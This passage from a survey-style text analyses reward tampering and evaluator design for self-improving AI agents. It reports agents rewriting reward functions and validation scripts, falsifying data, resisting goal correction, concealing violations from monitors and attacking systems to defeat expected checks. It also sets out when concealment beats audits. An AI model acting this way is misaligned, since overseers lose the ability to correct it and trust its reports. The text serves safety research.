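| Plan | Scored by the reward function in force later | Scored by the one in force now | Scored by what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and push in both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Flip θ_diamond, then push in everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Visit the user, then push in the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

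A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it chooses the plan worth 3. It flips θ_diamond because the altered function will give it more reward, although the user is worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

The user's correction and the agent's flip change the same two numbers, so no one can tell from a record of the values which change was tampering. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as breaking the conditions under which the designers expect the reward function to end up right. In the grid, the agent does this if it flips a value itself or walks around the user.

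### Scoring the future by today's reward function

According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, when he designed the Gödel machine. The machine could rewrite any part of its code, including its reward function, so he had it judge simulated futures by its reward function at the time of the decision. For a decision at step k, the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ) over later steps t, rather than the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and θₜ the reward function at step t. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation.

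The agent now uses the scores in the table's middle column. Flipping θ_diamond scores only 1, so the agent no longer has a motive to tamper. But it still has the wrong goal, and visiting the one person who could correct it scores −1.

The agent avoids the user only if it foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent TI-considering (TI stands for time-inconsistency); it can also be called change-aware. It predicts that after a correction it would push in the diamond, which is a loss under its current reward function, so it walks around the user and collects rocks. This behaviour illustrates AI researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents will tend to preserve their goals, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones.

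A change-blind agent, which Everitt and colleagues call TI-ignoring, plans as if it will always act on its current reward function. It expects to collect two rocks whichever squares it crosses, so it has no reason to detour to flip a value or avoid the user. It takes the direct route past the user, who corrects its reward function, and then collects the diamond. The designers get the outcome they wanted because the agent wrongly predicted its own behaviour.

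Because of this indifference, a change-blind agent may push rocks into the goal area and have to push them out again after a correction. It also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between change-aware and change-blind agents depends on whether such protection matters more than the user's freedom to make changes. Designers may sometimes make this choice unintentionally when they pick a learning algorithm. Earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, are naturally change-aware, while Q-learning, which assumes the best next action, may be naturally change-blind.

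For the coding agent, the equivalent remedy is to score each candidate with the incumbent's script. An edit that only hard-codes the accuracy as 1.0 then gains nothing. But a candidate might combine that edit with a better search routine. In that case, it scores 58 under the old script, the gate keeps it, and the altered script is used from the next round. A change-aware agent would object to the accuracy edit because it would foresee later versions making choices that are bad by its current standards. It would object for the same reason if the designers tried to replace a faulty script with a better one that gave high scores to different repairs.

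The results also depend on three assumptions. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might rewrite its goals to persuade others that it will cooperate. A scoring script on a shared disk is unlikely to meet this condition, because people and other programs consult it. Second, rewards must depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself. Third, for a change-aware agent, the reward function must reveal nothing about how the world works, or the agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction.

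### Reward functions the agent cannot influence

Another remedy lets the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. The agent treats the right reward function as a fact that it can learn about but cannot change. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such an agent.

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward function the user has in mind and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about it. The agent gains nothing by flipping a value in the grid, because that does not change what the user wants. If it trusts the user's corrections, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects the diamond.

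The difficulty is deciding how much to trust each piece of evidence. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user wants rocks and believes that corrections are right 80% of the time. After the user asks for diamonds, the probability that the user wants them is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31,

so the agent goes on collecting rocks. It would be right to do so if its two starting figures were accurate. If they are wrong, it has overruled a valid correction. The agent cannot learn from experience how reliable corrections are, because it never observes the true reward, so the designers have to specify this in advance.

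The alternative is a counterfactual reward function. The agent works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects the diamond whatever has happened to the actual values. This method needs an accurate prediction of events that never took place, but not a figure for the reliability of corrections. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy, for example a correction to something the agent did only because it followed a different policy.

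| Agent | What it does in the grid | Attitude to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to 1 and collects everything | Accepts or avoids it, whichever pays more |
| Change-aware | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists it |
| Change-blind | Passes the user and collects the diamond | Indifferent |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user first, then collects the diamond | Seeks it, but discounts corrections it considers unreliable |
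| Counterfactual | Collects the diamond | Follows corrections it predicts under the harmless policy |

Agents of the last two kinds can prepare for several possible goals at once, which may make them more careful about side effects. They also have a reason to seek information, which Everitt and colleagues note could lead them to forcibly interrogate the user. As a compromise, they suggest an agent that learns what the user wants but is change-blind about the learning procedure. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can switch it off, and the agent has no reason to prevent this.

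### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues had earlier turned the argument about goal preservation into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will use next. (A utility function plays the same role here as a reward function.) They assume the agent can make any modification at any time, so a safety guarantee also covers agents with less freedom. They measure performance by the original utility function, which they assume expresses what the designers want.

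The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each move. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that normal play would earn 0.6 per move on average, and that play after the edit would earn 0.1 because the agent would no longer care about winning. If each later move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a constant reward of x per move is worth 10x in total. The paper compares three agents that value the edit differently.

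| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Version it expects to choose later moves | Value without the edit | Value with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force later | Current or edited | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The current one | Edited | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent always gains by making the edit, since no other plan can be worth more than 10. Afterwards it has no reason to play well. Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its maximum utility, which could make it hard to stop. In a milder case, it would not care whether anyone shut it down.

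The ignorant agent is indifferent to the edit because it expects to play as before. It might therefore damage itself by accident, for example by picking an edit at random from options it considers equal.

The realistic agent rejects the edit. The theorem states that if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, in any situation that actually arises. Bill Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The 2016 theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties between them. The designers don't need to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless edits, such as switching to a faster routine.

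Everitt, Filan and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its current utility function. Harmless here means harmless by the standard of that utility function, which may itself be faulty. A realistic agent with a faulty utility function will resist correction, as the change-aware agent did in the grid. If its designers planned to update its utility function as it learned, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because trying something unfamiliar usually has a lower expected value than doing what already works.

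The ignorant agent is essentially the change-blind agent under another name. The 2016 paper treats its indifference as a defect, since nothing stops the agent from damaging itself, while the gridworld paper treats it as a way to keep an agent correctable. A designer who is confident in the utility function should prefer the realistic agent, but Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that confidence.

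The theorem also does not rule out sensor tampering. A realistic chess agent would not replace its utility function, but it might alter the chessboard program to make it report wins.

### Agents that are only nearly rational

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak replied in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) that the 2016 guarantee fails for agents that are not perfectly rational. They examined four imperfections: sometimes choosing a suboptimal action, having slightly wrong values, having an inaccurate model of the world, and discounting the future at the wrong rate. The damage from suboptimal actions can grow exponentially over time, while the damage from the other three does not grow.

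For example, suppose the chess agent, whose discount factor is 0.9, accepts any action whose total value is within 0.1 of the best available, and no plan can be worth more than 10. If the agent cannot modify itself, it may lose up to 0.1 at every move, and its discounted losses add up to at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

An agent that can choose its successor may accept one that will do badly later, because it discounts later losses. Suppose it discounts by a factor of 0.9 per move and tolerates any loss worth up to 0.1 today. It could then accept a loss as large as 0.1/0.9ᵏ that starts k moves from now. At k = 44 this exceeds 10, the most the agent can lose, so it could adopt a successor today that will be worthless from 44 moves on. An agent that could not modify itself would apply the 0.1 limit afresh at every move, but the successor need not have any such limit.

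This worst case requires the agent to choose one of the bad successors it tolerates. Random mistakes would usually do less harm. A search that favours some other quantity, such as speed or an inflated score, is more dangerous because it can repeatedly select errors of the same kind. The result also gives designers a reason to test whole sequences of successors, since each change may look almost harmless to the version that makes it.

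### From a training curriculum to ordinary work

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training on mild dishonesty could lead a language model to tamper with its evaluator. They trained a model in a sequence of environments that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. The model first earned reward by echoing users' political views, then by praising poor work, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. The final environment, which they used only for testing, gave the model a mock copy of its own training code, including the function that computed its reward.

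The model rewrote that function in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also took steps to hide the change. A model that had not gone through the curriculum never tampered in 100,000 trials, so chance cannot explain the difference. Retraining the model not to game the early environments made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the curriculum did not prevent tampering either.

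The rate was low, and the researchers had deliberately rewarded each step towards tampering. But a self-improving system may propose many edits, and each is another chance to tamper. If each edit independently tampered at this rate, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 edits would be about three in four, and a gate that used the altered score would select it.

Later models have tampered without such a curriculum. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, ordinary reinforcement learning with write access to the tests was enough. Agents given a target can also tamper without any training during the task. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares agents ordered to reach a target with agents given only an incentive to reach it. In a medical billing task, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused an order to reach the target by assigning patients to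 more expensive categories. When it had only a financial incentive, it overwrote the script that assigned billing codes and the one that validated claims, so that more cases qualified for higher payments.

According to the benchmark paper, the incentive did more harm than the order because an order to reach a target despite some risk makes the conflict obvious, so the agent can refuse. An agent with only an incentive may come to see the safeguard as a defect that stands in the way of the target. In another task, Qwen3.6-27B reported a disappointing result honestly under orders, but under incentive pressure it overwrote the patients' satisfaction scores to reach the threshold. This was sensor tampering, since it falsified the data rather than changing the threshold. These are individual cases selected to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how common it is.

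Clear instructions can greatly reduce cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Two Claude models followed the specification without further guidance. The other five cheated in 88% of the cases that had a matching version with clearer instructions. Adding one sentence stating which requirement took priority reduced this to zero. No model edited the test file in any of the 280 episodes with that sentence, and in 279 of them the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict.

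The agents that cheated had often described the tests as "the source of truth" or treated the rule against cheating as applying only to normal cases. So they may have misjudged which evaluator mattered. As in Hoang's chess experiment, a clearer instruction helps only if the designers already know about the conflict.

The problem also occurs outside tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in about 2% of them and misrepresented success at a similar rate, or roughly 170 sessions each. Neither figure measures evaluator tampering specifically, since an agent can overstate its success without altering any scoring code.

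An agent that edits a test may only want the task to count as finished, rather than wanting reward for its own sake. Such an agent might leave other scoring code alone, while one that wants reward would have a reason to alter any evaluator it could reach.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tries to separate these motives. The researchers take versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and train them on artificial documents. The documents describe how the preferences of the model's grader differ from those of another authority, such as its users or the law. If the model's behaviour shifts towards the grader's supposed preferences, this suggests that it has learned to pursue whatever produces its reward.

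*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) did not find the original study's effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This kind of training therefore does not automatically produce reward-seeking, though one negative result in an open model is weak evidence about larger commercial models. The method may also become less reliable because more capable models might recognise the artificial documents as false, as a commenter on the original study suggested.

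### A safety monitor is another evaluator

Developers often respond to such behaviour by adding a monitor that inspects an agent's actions or reasoning and penalises violations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) accepts that a monitor will catch many obvious cases, but points out that it then becomes part of the reward function. Training maximises the combined result of the task's checker, any reward model and the monitor, so an error in any of the three can raise the reward.

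Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives in training of this kind. The agent gains reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. In the simplest case, training favours a violation when

gain from the violation > probability of detection × penalty.

Suppose a mission is worth 10, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% if it breaks them. Breaking them raises its expected reward from 4 to 9, a gain of 5. With a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 4, so the agent still gains by breaking the rules. Raising the penalty to 30 makes the expected penalty 6, which is more than the gain. But if further training makes the agent better at avoiding detection and the chance falls to 10%, the expected penalty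 drops to 3 and the agent again gains by breaking the rules.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent. If the monitor detects 20% of violations but wrongly penalises 5% of runs that follow the rules, breaking the rules raises the chance of a penalty by only 15 percentage points. With a penalty of 30, this adds an expected loss of 4.5, which is less than the gain of 5.

Baum argues that such training teaches agents to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence about what the designers want. It can also favour motivated reasoning, even if the reward doesn't score the reasoning. If reasoning that excuses a violation leads to a more highly rewarded action, training reinforces both. The excuses reported in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* fit this account, though they could equally be honest misreadings of conflicting instructions.

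Baum thinks separate alignment training may not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them. Better monitors help but lead to a contest in which more training can make the agent less safe. The analysis shows which behaviour the reward favours, but a particular model may not learn that behaviour, because it may never discover a violation that increases its reward in training, or it may keep a habit of following rules from earlier training.

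Economists have long studied a similar problem in law enforcement, where large fines can make up for rare inspections. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, adapt this work to agents that can hide their violations. An AI developer has an advantage over a government, because it writes the agent's objective and can set penalties far larger than any person could pay. For each way of concealing a violation, the required audit rate is

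(gain − cost of concealment) / (chance that an audit still finds the evidence × penalty).

Suppose an agent gains 5 by breaking the rules, loses 1,000 if caught and can't conceal the evidence. If an audit finds the evidence half the time, the developers need to audit just over 1% of runs to make breaking the rules a net loss on average. If the agent can give up 2 to cut the audit's chance of finding the evidence to 5%, they need to audit just over 6%. If it can give up 2 to erase the evidence completely, it gains 3 whatever the audit rate and penalty. The developers then have to preserve the evidence better, make the agent give up more to conceal it, or reduce the gain from breaking the rules.

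Stronger auditing deters some agents, but it also gives those that continue more reason to conceal their violations, so auditors may catch a smaller share. A drop in alarms is therefore a poor measure of a monitor's success, since better behaviour and better concealment would both cause it.

Gans and Holden apply their model to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means, but they went on attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had obtained the answers and wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the expectation of a monitor was enough to cause further harm. The evidence of the main violation survived. Gans and Holden blame two choices by the developer. It set too small a penalty, since a disqualified agent could lose only its credit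 for the task. It also fixed the grading method in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out about it. Choosing the audit at random after the agent has acted would remove that reason.

According to Gans and Holden, the agents' message board dealt mainly with tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. When stopping earns nothing and detection only forfeits the reward, a violation with no other downside is never worse for the agent than stopping. Suppose a violation earns 10 half the time and nothing when the monitor detects it, so it is worth 5 on average. A credit of 6 for reporting that a task seems impossible would make stopping better than cheating, but it would also lead the agent to give up on a solvable task where honest work is worth 4. If detection also carries a penalty of 8, the violation is worth only 1 on average. A credit of 2 then makes stopping better than cheating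 but still worse than honest work.

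## Can an agent judge itself by tests or judges of its own making?

In the cases so far, the designers controlled the evaluator, and an agent that altered it was tampering. Many self-improving systems instead let the agent write its own tests or grade its own answers, because people cannot rewrite the tests after every edit. Such an agent breaks no rule when it changes its evaluator, but its scores can still become meaningless if the same misunderstanding shapes both its work and its evaluation of that work.

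Suppose the coding agent believes that every fourth year is a leap year, when in fact century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. It writes a calendar function that gives February 1900 a 29th day, and a test that expects one. The test passes, even though the test runner and scoring script work correctly and the agent isn't trying to cheat. Locking the test file afterwards would preserve the mistake.

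### Tests that repeat the program's mistakes

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how writing code first affects the tests that language models write. The study collected faulty programs that five models had written for standard programming tasks, then had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. The study excluded the most obvious faults, so both figures are lower than they would be for typical bugs. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly found that models that saw buggy code wrote more tests that treated the bug as correct behaviour and fewer that exposed it.

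Writing the tests first therefore helps, but it does not remove mistakes that the model would make either way. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), when a model chose the test inputs and a correct program supplied the expected outputs, the model's solutions scored up to 5% higher than on the real tests. When the model supplied the outputs too, they scored up to 40% higher. This suggests that wrong expected outputs do more damage than poorly chosen inputs. The self-written tests still caught some errors.

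### Ten rounds of rewriting a game player

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that repeatedly rewrite both their programs and their tests. Language models wrote programs to play Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and a few tests and lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model read the current code and test results, then edited the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers separately measured how well the final program played over 30 hidden episodes. They call the mismatch between a high self-score and poor hidden performance the verifier-deployment gap.

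Without protection against bad edits, seven models playing five games produced 35 final programs. All had self-scores of at least 0.70, but 15 played worse than a random player. In Pong, GPT-5.5's program had a self-score of 1.00 but a game score of −21, the lowest possible. Programs from five of the other six models also scored −21.

Random play in Pong scores −20.7, so those agents had mostly failed to find a useful strategy. In other runs, agents found a useful strategy and then lost it. In Breakout, a program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-test pass rate stayed close to 1.00.

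Some of the gap may exist because the hidden episodes used conditions that the agents could not observe, such as a chance that the game would repeat the previous action. People who did not know about these conditions might also have written tests that missed the same failures.

Guo and colleagues also tried making the self-written tests stricter. One rule let the agent strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and another required each candidate to beat a trivial player. In Breakout, each rule gave worse results than no protection for four of the six models. An agent can satisfy the first rule by adding demanding tests for situations that rarely matter. It can satisfy the second with a candidate that beats the trivial player but is much worse than the incumbent.

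### A limit on what a gate can learn

A general bound explains why more self-examination may not help. Suppose a gate uses only evidence available to the agent, such as the code, the self-written tests and their results. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of this evidence when the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent, and P₋ the distribution when the candidate is worse. The total variation distance, TV, between P₊ and P₋ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.

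Suppose the gate accepts whenever the evidence falls in some set A. It wrongly rejects a good candidate with probability α = 1 − P₊(A) and wrongly accepts a bad one with probability β = P₋(A). Therefore

α + β = 1 − [P₊(A) − P₋(A)] ≥ 1 − TV.

For example, suppose 95% of good candidates pass all their own tests, but so do 90% of bad ones. If the gate uses only whether a candidate passed, TV is 0.05 and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. Requiring a pass reaches this minimum, wrongly rejecting 5% of good candidates and accepting 90% of bad ones. If an outside test passes 95% of good candidates and only 20% of bad ones, requiring a pass on that test lowers the total to 0.25.

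The bound allows self-written tests to be informative. If good and bad candidates produce very different results on them, TV is large and a gate can use them. In the leap-year mistake the results are identical, because the faulty program and a correct one would each pass the tests written alongside it.

### A sealed audit

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but they no longer decide whether to keep an edit. A fixed program outside the agent's control runs the incumbent and the candidate on hidden game instances, which differ from those in the final measurement. If their average scores are b and c, the gate accepts the candidate when

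c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|),

where δ and ρ set how large a drop it tolerates.

SEAL has four conditions. The system chooses the audit, so the agent cannot pick easy cases. The agent never sees the cases or the scores, so it cannot tailor its program to them. It receives only an accept or a reject each round, so it learns at most ten bits about the audit in ten rounds. After a rejection, the system restores the whole previous version, including its tests, so that the next round does not build on a bad edit.

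The tolerance allows for noisy scores but also lets the score decline gradually. If ρ were 10%, a candidate scoring 18 could replace an incumbent scoring 20, and the next candidate would then be compared with 18. Ten such steps would reduce the score to about 7. The statistical acceptance rules discussed later address this accumulated error.

The table gives average final scores in Breakout over three runs. The number after each ± is half the range between the highest and lowest run. A random player scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5. The second column of results is for a gate that uses the agent's own tests and restores the old version after a rejection.

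| Model | No protection | Gate using own tests | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
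| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models did better with SEAL than with no protection, which is good evidence that it helps, but three runs per model are too few to say by how much. Doubao's three runs with SEAL were up to 52 points apart. The evidence for keeping the audit scores secret is weaker. Revealing them made no difference for DeepSeek and little for Gemini, although Doubao and GPT-5.5 did much worse. Ten rounds may also be too few for an agent to exploit the scores.

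A smaller comparison gave every method the same number of candidates. Across four models, the average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. So most of the gain came from being able to reject an edit and go back, even when the agent's own tests decided which edits to reject. Those tests did less well in the main results, particularly for GPT-5.5 and Doubao.

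In three other games, SEAL improved the final score in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. GPT-5.5's Pong score rose from −21 to −6, but DeepSeek and MiniMax stayed at −21. This may be because a gate can preserve a good strategy only after the agent finds one.

The hidden audit is still a proxy. In one longer Breakout run, SEAL accepted an edit that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the final measurement score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further losses but left that loss in place.

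### Models that grade their own answers

Developers often use a language model as the judge for tasks whose results can't be computed like a game score, such as writing a persuasive essay. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each new prompt and score each of its own answers out of five. They then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the updated model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

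Over two rounds of this training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. When it judged answers, its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its own answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which decided the wins, may favour long answers. In a small blind comparison, the researchers themselves also preferred the later versions. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their method.

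*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, in which the same model compares its own judgements and trains itself to judge better. This can correct careless judgements, but it is less likely to correct an error the model makes in all three roles.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) showed that self-judging can fail badly on school mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered each problem with its extended reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy to about 20%. The same model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones, and training favoured the answers it accepted over those it rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but still only about 20% were correct. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

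Earlier experiments on over-optimisation found a similar divergence with fixed reward models. Here the size of the divergence has a simple limit. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy is then

(1 − a)f − ar ≤ 1 − a.

The gap reached 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.8 that an accuracy of 0.2 allows. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was about 0.84 on a related set of problems, and the gap was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest where the model is usually wrong, which is also where it most needs to improve.

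Other judges had the same weakness. Zhou assembled a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. After self-play, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average, up from 44%. Training against the panel itself made the problem worse, and made a larger judge outside the panel easier to fool. All the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so answers that become more plausible without becoming more correct tend to fool them all.

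Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging cut the acceptance rate on the same model's wrong answers from 72% to 1%. Merely telling the judge to solve the problem first had not been enough. If the judge works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Using this kind of judge in training prevented the inflation, although accuracy did not rise.

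This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. With its reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B could, and it got 93% right. On programming tasks, writing a solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A self-improving agent working at the limit of its ability may have the same problem. Judging independently also fails if the judge and the agent tend to make the same mistakes, as with the leap years.

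The failure is not inevitable either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, only three of five training runs showed the inflation.

### Evolving the judge along with the agent

A fixed judge can become too easy to satisfy as the agent improves, but a judge that the agent rewrites freely can drift towards approving anything. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid both problems. It keeps an archive of versions, each containing agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge them, and another agent that edits the code. The system is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

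The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, the same frozen evaluator judges all the task agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For reviewers of scientific papers, the anchor consists of past accept-or-reject decisions; for graders of mathematical proofs, it consists of human grades; and for code reviewers, it consists of patches already known to be good or bad.

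At the end of an epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if its cautious estimate of accuracy on the anchor is higher. The estimate is the fifth percentile of a probability distribution that reflects how many examples the evaluator has judged. An evaluator that got 9 out of 10 right has an estimate of about 0.64, while one that got 80 out of 100 right has about 0.73, so the second would win. If every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, a replacement's true accuracy there can be at most 2η lower than its predecessor's.

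The system then erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator. If it kept them, the ranking would mix two standards. In a control run without erasure, the new evaluator barely changed the ranking.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that the anchor makes successive evaluators comparable, but not the scores they give to the agents' work. A rising score from one epoch to the next could reflect a better paper or a different reviewer, so the final comparison needs judges that stay the same.

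### What the Red Queen experiments show

The baseline in these experiments was a similar search with a fixed evaluator. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the co-evolved coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks and the baseline's coder passed 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks out of 28. On Polyglot, a second programming benchmark, the rates were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166. However, the co-evolved search used fewer tokens.

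It is also unclear how much the co-evolved code reviewer's judgements contributed. On DeepSWE, every reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed their tests. The last accepted 21% of failing patches and 35% of passing ones, so it distinguished them better but rejected most of the passing ones. The search had produced the winning coder before that reviewer took over. Co-evolution may have produced the result in another way, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed parts that the coder and reviewer shared.

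The gains look larger for writing papers, where no test suite exists. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the co-evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of the baseline's. One of the four reviewers had evolved in the same search as the writer, but the advantage remains when that reviewer is excluded (about 44% against 26%).

Shared errors between the judges are a more serious concern. Chen and colleagues show how they distort such a comparison. Suppose training raises the amount by which the original judge overrates the work by B, and the final judge shares a fraction λ of that bias. On average,

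measured gain = true gain + λB.

If the papers improve by 2 points and the bias in their scores grows by 10, a final judge that shares half of that bias (λ = 0.5) will score the gain as 7 points. All four reviewers on the panel ran on GPT-5.5, as did the writer, so λ could be large. No human experts read the papers, so the size of the true gain is unknown.

Proof writing was harder. The best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, ahead of the baseline at 3.73 and a human-designed system at 4.07. When the grader from the prover's own search was excluded from the scoring, the prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The human-designed system also produced more proofs that earned full marks.

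A further experiment, with a weaker model, shows why a fixed judge is a problem. A reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, which left the search with no way to measure further improvement. When the reviewer could be replaced, the run's own reviewer still accepted about 90%. The two figures come from different reviewers, so they are not directly comparable, but the second is high enough to suggest that the evolving reviewer was also lenient towards the writer.

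A reviewer can be accurate on the anchor and still be this lenient, because the anchor contains only papers written by people. The baseline's reviewer judged 88% of those papers correctly, yet it accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI-written papers at similar rates, but judged only 80% of the human ones correctly.

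Under that reward, every paper in the collection counts as a mistake, whatever its quality. Equal acceptance rates are the right result only if the AI-written papers are about as good as the human ones, which nobody measured. In a blog post about the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe these as early results from short runs and accept that the evaluators are limited to what the anchor can already measure. They hope to get past that limit by adding objectives like this one, but each added objective is a new proxy that cannot be checked against the anchor.

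## How can the rule that updates the agent be selected for the wrong thing?

The coding agent's update rule, the routine that prompts the model for an improvement, is part of the harness, so the agent can rewrite it. Some process must then select which version to keep. If it relies on a proxy, Goodhart's law applies to how the agent learns as well as to what it does.

### Policies, update rules and selection

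The agent now has three levels. Its policy determines how it repairs programs, its update rule changes the policy in response to scores, and a selection process chooses the update rule, for example by running several versions for a few rounds and keeping the one that raises the score most. Researchers call the policy's learning the inner loop, and the process that selects or tunes the update rule the outer loop. Machine learning applied to the outer loop is called meta-learning.

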